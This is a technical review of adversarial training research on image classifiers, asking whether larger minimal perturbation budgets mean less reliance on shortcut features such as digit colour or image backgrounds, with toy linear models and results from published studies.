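Testing on more images does not remove the uncertainty from the random seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.057 percentage points. But the share of test images for which a verifier could prove robustness at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, with a mean of 54.3%. Networks that scored high on one half of the images also scored high on the other half, so the differences were not due to the choice of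 images.

These figures make the budgets seem more variable than they probably are. The average share of proven images fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. In this range, changing every budget by 0.001 would change the share by about 30 points, enough to account for the whole standard deviation. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, which had five minutes for each proof and may have run out of time more often on some networks. A shift of 0.001 could determine which of two similar models appears more robust, but it could not explain a gap like the one between 0.05 and 0.32.

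The experimenter can cover both sources of uncertainty by resampling the networks as well as the images. A simpler method is to calculate the average budget for each network and treat these averages as the data. For example, if the averages have a standard deviation of 0.01 between standard networks and 0.02 between robust ones, then with ten networks of each kind, a difference of 0.27 between the two group means would have a 95% interval of about ±0.015.

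The effect of the shortcut is harder to measure. In the two-by-two design, it is the difference between the gains on biased and unbiased digits. Estimating it involves all four kinds of model, so the interval widens to about ±0.02, and a difference of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from zero. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 40 networks of each kind.

### The missing experiment on biased digits

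No published study appears to have measured the smallest perturbation that forces a chosen misclassification for both standard and robustly trained models on biased digits. Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the size of this perturbation fourfold on ordinary grey digits. These digits have no planted colour shortcut, so the increase cannot come from the robust network relying less on one.

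*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) compares how standard and adversarially trained networks use colour, but it measures accuracy rather than minimal perturbation budgets. In one test, it adds coloured outlines that leave the content of the images intact. These outlines can greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

To infer from a larger perturbation budget that a network relies less on shortcuts, we therefore need separate evidence on how adversarial training changes the features a network uses, as well as direct tests of shortcut use.

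## Why a larger budget is read as less reliance on shortcuts

The usual reading of a larger minimal budget, as a sign of less reliance on shortcuts, rests on a four-step argument:

1. A shortcut is easy to alter. A slight change of tint may turn the typical colour of a 3 into that of an 8.
2. A model that relies on the shortcut changes its answer when the shortcut changes, so a small perturbation is enough to fool it.
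3. Adversarial training confronts the model with such perturbations and raises the loss when they succeed, so the model learns to rely on something else.
4. A model with a larger minimal budget therefore relies less on the shortcut.

The weak point is the phrase "easy to alter". A person with a paint program can easily recolour a digit whatever the colours are, but an attacker limited by a norm can do so easily only if the two colours are close under that norm. The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that altering the shortcut takes a smaller perturbation than altering the core feature. Step 3 also requires ε_train to be large enough to alter the shortcut.

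### A two-feature example

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. The first number is the shape, x₁ = 0.2y, which always has the same sign as the label. The second is the colour, which equals cy in 95% of the training images and −cy in the rest. The strength of a feature is its distance from zero, so the shape has strength 0.2 and the colour has strength c.

A linear model gives a share s of its weight to the colour and the rest to the shape, and its answer is the sign of (1 − s)x₁ + sx₂. Under ℓ∞, an attacker with a limit of ε can move both numbers by ε, which changes this sum by ε. If the colour matches the label, the minimal budget is therefore an average of the two strengths, weighted by how much the model uses each feature:

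$$\varepsilon^* \;=\; 0.2\,(1-s) + c\,s$$

The table compares a faint colour (c = 0.05) with a strong one (c = 1.0). Accuracy is for test images with random colours.

| Weight on colour | Budget, faint colour | Accuracy, faint colour | Budget, strong colour | Accuracy, strong colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 100% |
| half | 0.125 | 100% | 0.60 | 50% |
| all | 0.05 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

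With the faint colour, the colour-only model flips at a budget of 0.05 and the shape-only model at 0.2, so the larger budget correctly identifies the model that uses shape. The budget also reveals a partial dependence on colour that accuracy on random colours misses. With the strong colour, the colour-only model flips at 1.0 and the shape-only model still flips at 0.2. It is then wrong to read a larger budget as less reliance on shortcuts, because the model with the largest budget ignores shape.

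Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 has a similar blind spot. Its attacks can reverse the faint colour in every image, so a colour-only model gets every training image wrong and a shape-only model gets them all right. With the strong colour, the attacks reverse neither feature. The colour-only model is wrong on the same 5% of images as before, and the attacks give it no additional reason to change. (Adversarial training can also increase reliance on a shortcut, as Wang and colleagues found in some of their simulations.)

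### Which digit shortcuts are small enough?

The coloured digits include both cases. People start to see a different digit in many grey images at ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 to 0.4, so the shape's strength is roughly in that range. In Kim and colleagues' palette, a colour-only model switches from 3 to 1 after a change of about 0.1. The ink of a 3 is dimmer than white, so the shape's strength falls to perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, but the colour is still weaker. With pure red and pure green, the switch takes 0.5, so the colour is stronger than the shape and the premise fails.

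Whether the corner patch takes a smaller change than the shape depends on the target and the norm. A patch-only model switches from 3 to 2 at an ℓ∞ size of 0.049, but from 3 to 8 only at 0.44, slightly more than changing the shape requires. Under ℓ2, the change from 3 to 8 has a size of only about 1.8, while changing 25 pixels by 0.5 to 1 each, which was often enough to change the digit people saw, has a size of 2.5 to 5. The premise therefore fails for 3 to 8 under ℓ∞ but probably holds under ℓ2.

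### Robust and non-robust features

The best-known evidence that adversarial training changes what a network uses comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

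$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, including non-robust ones. In adversarial training, the attacker can change the input so that a non-robust feature indicates a wrong label, so relying on that feature raises the loss.

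In the two-feature example with ε = 0.1, the shape's correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.5 under attack. The colour's correlation starts at 0.9. It falls to −1.1 for the faint colour, which is therefore non-robust, but only to 0.8 for the strong colour. By these definitions, a strong shortcut is more robustly useful than the shape.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features exist in real data. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5 to make a standard network choose a target class, then relabelled the image as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the targets were random. Accuracy was 43.7% when each class always had the same wrong target. The second result is more convincing because the visible content of the training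 images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. When they used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations instead, accuracy was only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets.

A second experiment removed features from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted image received the first image's label. They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way, and repeated the procedure with a standard network as the guide:

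| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 of 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images from a standard network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images from a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last row shows that a network can gain robustness from its training images alone, without any attacks during its own training, but the size of the gain is less certain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that standard training on such images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

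These experiments support the claim that adversarial training moves a network away from features that small perturbations can reverse. They don't show that it moves the network away from shortcuts, because whether a feature is robust doesn't determine whether it is a shortcut. The non-robust features in CIFAR-10 predicted the labels of ordinary test images, whereas a colour shortcut stops working once the colours change.

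Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this possibility, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs". If adversarial training removes only these, the minimal budget grows while the network keeps using the same features.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. In this model there are two classes, and each feature follows a normal distribution with mean μ or −μ, depending on the class, and variance σ². A standard classifier gives each independent feature the weight μ/σ². For small training budgets under ℓ2, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training replaces the variance with a larger one:

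$$\sigma_r^2 \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

The term 1/λ grows with the training budget. The table uses 1/λ = 0.1 and three made-up features:

| Feature | Mean | Variance | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Faint colour | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Strong colour | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 7.3 |

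The faint colour's weight falls from ten times the shape's to slightly less than the shape's. The strong colour's weight also falls, but it is still almost nine times the shape's. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, or built-in preference for some features over others. Here the prior favours features that are large in the attacker's norm, whether or not they determine the label.

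### Small shortcuts planted in the training data

Research on data poisoning provides a more direct test. In the attacks it studies, someone slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that networks trained on them fail on normal images. One motive is to stop others from using the images without permission. Many of these alterations add a faint pattern that predicts the label, which the network can use as a shortcut.

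*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposed adversarial training as a defence. The reason it should work is simple. If p is the planted change and its size is at most ε_train, the training attack can undo it by choosing δ = −p. The worst loss around the altered image is therefore at least as large as the loss on the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta,\,x+p+\delta,\,y) \;\ge\; L(\theta, x, y)$$

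A network that makes the left side small must also do well on the original images.

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared four earlier methods of planting changes in CIFAR-10 training images, all limited to an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Standard training on the altered images gave 8.6% to 22.7% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 94.2% when the training images were unaltered. Adversarial training with the same limit gave 77.4% to 83.7%, close to the 82.2% it gave with unaltered training images.

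However, this protection has a limit. Tao and colleagues planted a change that strengthens weak features already present in the images. In their mathematical model, each weak feature has a strength of η, and the change adds ε to it. A training budget of ε cancels only the added part, so the best robust classifier still uses every weak feature. It drops them only when the training budget reaches ε + η. With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, for example, the classifier uses all the weak features at a training budget of 0.05 or 0.06, but none at 0.07.

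On CIFAR-10, this change raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1% but lowered its accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 47.0% to 35.4%. Increasing the training budget from 8/255 to 14/255 raised accuracy under attack to 48.6%. The size of the shortcut relative to the training budget therefore affects robustness in practice as well as in the model.

A shortcut can also be tiny to a person and large under the norm used in training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, chose one pixel position and one extreme colour for each class and changed that pixel in every training image of the class. They compared it with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, limited to an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. These are accuracies on normal CIFAR-10 test images:

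| Training | No shortcut | Faint pattern | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 11.1% |
| Cutout | 94.8% | 25.8% | 61.7% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 51.7% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.5% | 85.1% | 44.9% |

Adversarial training completely removes the effect of the faint pattern but does nothing against the single pixel, which changes by far more than 8/255 (about 0.03), so the training attacks can hardly affect it. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, and RandAugment, which applies random edits, work better because they sometimes remove or disturb the pixel. Adding adversarial training to RandAugment worsened the single-pixel result.

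To confirm that the standard network had learned the shortcut, Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto other images. The network predicted the class associated with the pixel in 72.4% of cases. The shortcut is a single pixel, the smallest possible change under ℓ0, and replacing it with another class's shortcut changes at most two pixels. An ℓ0 budget should therefore reveal a network's reliance on the shortcut, while an ℓ∞ budget might make the same network look robust.

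Other sparse patterns have similar effects on standard networks. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, set an average of 22 of the 3,072 colour values in each image to full brightness, using a different pattern for each class. Accuracy on normal images fell from over 70% to at most 40%.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that is harder to interpret. They pasted a small coloured rectangle, different for each class, into photographs of traffic signs, then retrained five networks on a mixture of clean and PGD-perturbed images. On the original photographs, the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) rose from 0.522 to 0.965 for one network and from 0.132 to 0.926 for another. These gains show an effect of adversarial training only if the retraining images still contained the rectangles.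 Retraining with a control attack, which should have helped less, gave almost the same scores, 0.964 and 0.925, so the PGD perturbations may not have been the main cause. Dankworth and colleagues conclude only that PGD can reduce reliance on small shortcuts to some extent, and they leave open the question of realistic biases.

### A toy model with known features

Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is known as superposition. Earlier work had found that adversarial training reduces this overlap, and Elimadi (2026) set out to explain why in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In real images, nobody knows in advance which features are robust, so Elimadi built artificial data with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. A strong feature can reach a value of 6 and a weak one only 0.2. A small network had to compress all 100 into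 20 numbers and reconstruct them.

Elimadi trained the network with and without ℓ2 attacks, at four levels of sparsity (the share of features that are zero in a typical input). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels. At the two highest levels, the standard network dropped none, so the network had enough capacity to represent the weak features, and the attacks caused the adversarially trained network to drop them.

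The result fits the idea that adversarial training removes features its attacks can overwhelm. By a rough calculation, the attacks had an ℓ2 size of 1 to 1.4, which is at least several times the largest value of a weak feature but less than a third of any active strong one. The clean split between strong and weak features is also partly due to the design. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, so they counted about 900 times as much in the squared reconstruction error, and dropping the weak ones increased that error very little. The task also has no labels and therefore no shortcuts. Nothing in the training would have removed an irrelevant colour if it had been one of the 30 strong features.

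### Coloured digits with random test colours

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) tested adversarial training on digits coloured much like those of Kim and colleagues, with random test colours and several levels of bias.

Adversarial training under ℓ∞ gave higher accuracy on the randomly coloured digits than either standard training or mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to small pixel changes including slight changes of colour, so the network learns to tolerate some variation in colour. The argument for reading a larger budget as less reliance on shortcuts assumes this mechanism, which works here on the kind of data people want to apply that reading to. However, the experiment measured accuracy rather than minimal budgets, and slight colour changes help less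 when the class colours are far apart.

Two methods that deliberately changed the colours did better still at every level of bias. Both use an image generator that can give one digit the colour of another while keeping its shape. RandMix picks the new colour at random. AdvMix searches for the colour that raises the loss most:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \;\max_{c'}\; L\big(\theta,\ \text{recolour}(x_i, c'),\ y_i\big)$$

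This is adversarial training with a set of allowed colours instead of a limit on pixel changes. A change from red to green is allowed even though its ℓ∞ size is 1.0, so the shortcut does not have to be small. However, the experimenter has to know that colour is irrelevant.

With a generator trained equally on all colours, RandMix reached 99.1% accuracy and AdvMix 99.2%. AdvMix's search matters more when some colours are rare. In a harder test with only red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, Gowal and colleagues trained the generator on 99.9% red digits. RandMix then rarely produced the other colours and reached 53.6%, while AdvMix found them and reached 85.0%.

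On photographs of faces with no planted shortcut, AdvMix raised test accuracy for all four attributes tested, such as whether the person is smiling. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised accuracy for smiling from 90.2% to 91.1% and lowered it for the other three attributes. At 8/255, it lowered accuracy for all four.

AdvMix also shows that a network can rely less on shortcuts without its minimal budget rising much. AdvMix training changes a digit's colour but does not make shape recognition robust to small pixel changes, so a network trained this way could ignore colour almost entirely and still have a small minimal budget.

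## When robust training increases reliance on the shortcut

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) proved this for a linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* and found the same tendency in networks trained on photographs. The effect depends on the norm of the training attacks and the size of the shortcut, so it need not contradict the favourable results of Gowal and colleagues on coloured digits.

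### A linear model under attack

The model predicts a number Y from a list of features X. Some features are core and the others are spurious, the usual word for shortcuts in this literature. With W for random noise, the data follow

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W$$

where the weights θᵒᵖᵗ are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core ones, so they help to predict Y, but they add nothing for a model that already has the core features. With unlimited data, standard training therefore arrives at θᵒᵖᵗ and ignores the shortcut.

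An attacker who may change X by up to ε pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. By Hölder's inequality, the largest possible push for a model with weights θ is ε‖θ‖_q, where q belongs to the dual norm. For normally distributed features, the average squared error under attack then has a closed form:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2\approx 0.36$$

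Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attack. When ε is zero, the loss is σ_θ². When ε is positive, large weights also raise the loss, and the attacker's norm determines which weights count as large.

Suppose there is one core feature, shape, and one spurious feature, colour. Both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares the loss of a model that gives shape a weight of 1 with that of a model that splits the weight equally:

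| Attack (ε = 0.5) | Shape only | Half shape, half colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, colour three times as large | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker has to divide a perturbation budget between shape and colour. If a model uses only shape, the attacker puts the whole budget into shape, which makes colour the more reliable feature. The reverse happens if the model uses only colour. The model that performs best under attack therefore uses both, although colour is the worse predictor without an attack.

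An ℓ∞ attacker that can move one feature by 0.5 can also move the other by 0.5, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection and only makes the prediction worse. This changes when colour has the larger scale. In the last row, a colour weight of 0.17 contributes as much to the prediction as a weight of 0.5 would at equal scale, and an attack of the same size has less effect. In this example, the best weights under ℓ∞ training include colour only if its scale is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times that of shape.

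Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ1 it levelled off at (m − c)/m, where c of the m features are core, and all features then had equal weight. Under ℓ∞ the share stayed at zero when all features had the same scale, but it grew with both ε and the scale of the spurious features when that scale was larger than the core features'.

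Another experiment broke the correlation between core and spurious features by adding random noise to their relationship. A model that used all features was always more sensitive to this change than one that used only the core features.

According to Moayeri and colleagues, ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial training lead to some reliance on spurious features, whatever the scale of those features. The scale still affects how much the model relies on them. In the two-feature example under ℓ2, a colour feature one third as large as the shape feature contributes at most a tenth as much to the prediction.

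The same reasoning applies to minimal budgets. In a linear classifier, let a be the strength of the shape and c that of the colour, and suppose the colour of the image matches its label. The largest minimal budget that any choice of weights can achieve is

$$\ell_1:\; a+c, \qquad \ell_2:\; \sqrt{a^2+c^2}, \qquad \ell_\infty:\; \max(a,c)$$

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the model with the largest budget always uses some colour. Under ℓ∞ it uses only the stronger feature.

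### Twenty networks and five benchmarks

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained networks. They took two common architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet photographs with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The natural shortcut in such photographs is the background. Four of the five benchmarks measure reliance on it:

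| Benchmark | Measure | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes | larger loss than standard in 9 of 10 networks | larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | accuracy lost when a land bird appears over water or the reverse | larger in 10 of 10 | larger in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10, 10 classes | effect of noise on the object compared with noise on the background | falls as the budget grows | falls |
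| Salient ImageNet-1M, 1,000 classes | the same for core and spurious regions | falls as the budget grows | no consistent fall |

On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched, compared with 9.7% for the standard network. The losses on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds generally grew with the training budget. ℓ2 training gave similar results on six other architectures.

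The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, contains photographs taken in people's homes of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Adversarially trained networks are worse classifiers in general. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur and noise but leaves the backgrounds in place, they lost only about as much as predicted. ObjectNet is weaker evidence about backgrounds than ImageNet-9, though, because a new viewpoint also changes the visible shape of an object.

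For Waterbirds and RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer, without attacks. The adversarial training came earlier, on ImageNet. These two tests therefore show that robust features carry more information about backgrounds, or less about objects, than standard features do. Neither test covers adversarial training on strongly biased data, which the comparison of digit models would involve.

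### A shortcut that makes a network harder to fool

Moayeri and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to whether a larger ε* indicates fewer shortcuts. They added a colour shortcut to CIFAR-10 by raising one colour channel of each image by 0.25. In the most biased version, 95% of the images in the first five classes had a red tint and 5% had a green one, and these proportions were reversed for the other five classes. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks in the standard way on versions with different degrees of bias, then attacked each network on test images with the same bias as its training data.

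The networks were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class better. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest bias was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain all of it. The networks with the most useful shortcut would therefore look the most robust if judged by their untargeted minimal budgets.

The size of the tint may explain this. Turning a red tint into a green one takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.25, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255 for these images. An attack within that limit can alter details of the object but can barely change the tint, which still favours five of the ten classes. If so, the tint should raise the budget much more for target classes with the other tint than for those with the same tint.

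The networks' reliance on the tint is an inference, because the experiment did not include test images with reversed tints. The result is not specific to colour, since making images brighter or darker according to their class had the same effect. In a third version, with adversarially trained networks and backgrounds that matched the class, accuracy also rose more under attack than on clean images in nearly all cases.

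### Bias strength and separability

Wang and colleagues asked when adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on the shortcut. The attacks in adversarial training change at every step, so the researchers analysed a simpler two-stage procedure. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data and perturbed every training example once to mislead it. They then fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples and compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

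The data have a core feature and a shortcut, and each follows a normal distribution around one of two opposite means. Two properties matter. The bias strength ζ is the probability that the shortcut agrees with the label. The separability of a feature measures how far apart its two groups lie relative to their spread:

$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where μ is the mean for one class and Σ the covariance. For a single feature with variance 1, this is just μ², so a feature that is easier to separate is also a larger one.

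With moderate bias, the ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy on the balanced test data over a broad range of separabilities. With extreme bias, they did so only if the core feature was easier to separate than the shortcut. If the shortcut was easier to separate and the bias was severe, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains under ℓ2.

A rough calculation reproduces the ℓ∞ pattern. Multiply each feature by the label (+1 or −1) and average over the training data. The result is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the shortcut. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, which matters more for the smaller one:

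| Bias ζ | Core mean μ₁ | Shortcut mean μ₂ | Core average | Shortcut average | Loses the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.3 | shortcut |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 | 1.8 to 1.7 | core feature |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 0.8 | shortcut |

In the first row, the shortcut is twice as large as the core feature but still loses more because it often disagrees with the label. This agrees with the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, where scale and correlation also multiply. A shortcut is attractive under ℓ∞ attack if it is both large and reliable.

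Wang and colleagues experimented only on synthetic two-dimensional data, where ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at each step, gave the same pattern. They did not test images, partly because nobody knows how to measure separability in images.

### Colour and the preference for simple features

Tests on larger networks suggest that adversarial training can make networks rely more on colour even without a planted shortcut. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* replaced every pixel of a test image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, a standard network classified 8.0% of these images correctly. Adversarially trained networks with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 reached 16.7%, 15.6% and 17.6%.

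The robust networks evidently get a little information from average colour. The standard network may also have learned more about colour than its 8.0% suggests, since a plain square looks nothing like its training images. The coloured outlines from the same paper have a larger effect. An outline 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet photograph, yet it reduced accuracy more than twice as much in robust networks as in standard ones. The size of the drop also varied more with the outline's colour in robust networks. Part of the drop may be unrelated to colour, because some of the outlines were white.

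The paper suggests that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity, so the network relies more on simple features such as colour. Standard networks already strongly prefer simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well with that feature alone. A feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands.

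In Shah and colleagues' best-known test, each image in the first class has a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the second has a 1 above a truck. Either half is enough to classify nearly every image, and one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced the accuracy of all four networks to chance, while replacing the photographs did not affect it.

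The preference for simple features can persist even when it reduces accuracy. In tests on artificial data, small networks used only a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, even though complex features in the same data were always correct.

This work partly supports the usual reading of minimal budgets. A network that uses one simple feature and ignores the others is easier to fool than one that combines them all, and attacks on the joined images put almost all of their ℓ2 perturbation into the digit. But adversarial training did not cure the preference. With an ℓ∞ training budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to at least 98%, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the photographs. (The accompanying table lists accuracies near 50% for random photographs, which would mean the opposite. The same table gives similar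 figures for the standard networks, so the column probably shows the results for random digits.)

Here the perturbation budget grew greatly, but the classifier still used the same feature. The digit is the shortcut if the task is to recognise vehicles.

Robustness and performance on shifted data can also benefit from different degrees of model simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to most attacks tended to improve with model complexity, unlike generalisation to shifted data.

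### How much of the disagreement remains?

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) states the favourable view strongly: adversarial training makes networks use intrinsic features rather than spurious ones. Yet it also blames the failure of one type of approach on perturbations that cannot distinguish the two. Most of the conflicting results fit together once the norm and the size of the shortcut are stated:

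| Shortcut | Training attacks | Size of the shortcut | Reliance after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class colours of digits (Gowal and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | often small | lower |
| Faint pattern (Wu and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | equal to the training budget | almost none |
| Single pixel (Wu and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | far above the training budget | still strong |
| Digit above a photograph (Shah and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | large | still complete |
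| Photographic background (Moayeri and colleagues) | ℓ2 | probably large | higher |
| Photographic background (Moayeri and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | probably large | mixed |

The joined images fit this explanation because training allowed perturbations of up to 0.3, almost ten times the customary limit for small photographs. Perturbations of that size can disrupt the car or truck far more easily than they can turn a 0 into a 1, so the digit is the safer feature for the classifier to rely on.

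Backgrounds are harder to assess, since nobody has measured their size in a way that allows a comparison with the object. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the ℓ∞ results differ between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M because a smaller change to the background is enough to suggest a wrong class when there are 1,000 classes. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also found a few ℓ∞-trained networks that relied on backgrounds less than standard ones did. Their theory cannot explain this, because standard training in their linear model already ignores spurious features, leaving no reliance for robust training to reduce.

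Large shortcuts may need a different kind of perturbation. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compute one perturbation for a whole training environment instead of one per image. The shared perturbation should capture what the images have in common, such as green grass, without changing the individual animals. In their controlled test with random backgrounds, this raised accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.6%.

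A more serious problem is that the size of a feature's margin does not always predict whether a network will learn it. Shah and colleagues also built data in which the complex features had three times the margin of the simple ones, which made them harder for an attacker to reverse. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks still used only the simple features, combining several of them to withstand attacks of up to 0.25. At 0.3 and above, the simple features were no longer enough, but the networks still did not learn the complex ones, and their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The closed-form loss describes the best possible model, which training may never find.

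### Strongly coloured digits

In the red and green digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is harder to change than shape with an ℓ∞ perturbation and predicts the training labels better. The linear analyses therefore predict that ℓ∞ training will not reduce reliance on colour and may increase it. Any increase would be small because the standard networks already relied heavily on colour.

A training budget of 0.3 is a particularly poor choice for these digits. Attacks of that size can make some shapes ambiguous but not the colours, so relying on colour lowers the training loss. Changing the training norm to ℓ2 would not help, because at 28 × 28 pixels it takes an ℓ2 change of about 6.7 to reach the midpoint between red and green, and a smaller change is often enough to alter the shape.

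In the palette of Kim and colleagues, the colours of a 3 and a 1 often overlap and are easier to change than the digits' shapes, so ℓ∞ training should instead reduce reliance on colour, as Gowal and colleagues found on similar digits.

These are predictions for coloured digits, not measurements. Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory does not cover colour. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, but in a coloured digit the same pixels carry both.

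The predictions also affect how to interpret results from the two-by-two design. If adversarial training raises the minimal budget more on biased digits than on unbiased ones, the robust model may have given up the colour shortcut. With red and green ink, it could equally have come to depend on colour more, because colour is the harder feature to change. A budget of 0.32 fits either explanation, since a model that used only colour could reach 0.5.

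## Testing for shortcuts directly

An experimenter who planted a colour shortcut in the training data can check for reliance on colour by changing the colours at test time, rather than inferring it from the size of the minimal budget.

### Accuracy on recoloured digits

The simplest test is to recolour the test set and measure accuracy. If the ten class colours are clearly distinct and assigned to digits at random, a model that uses only colour is right about 10% of the time, while one that uses only shape is as accurate as before. If every digit instead gets the colour of another class, the colour-only model is always wrong.

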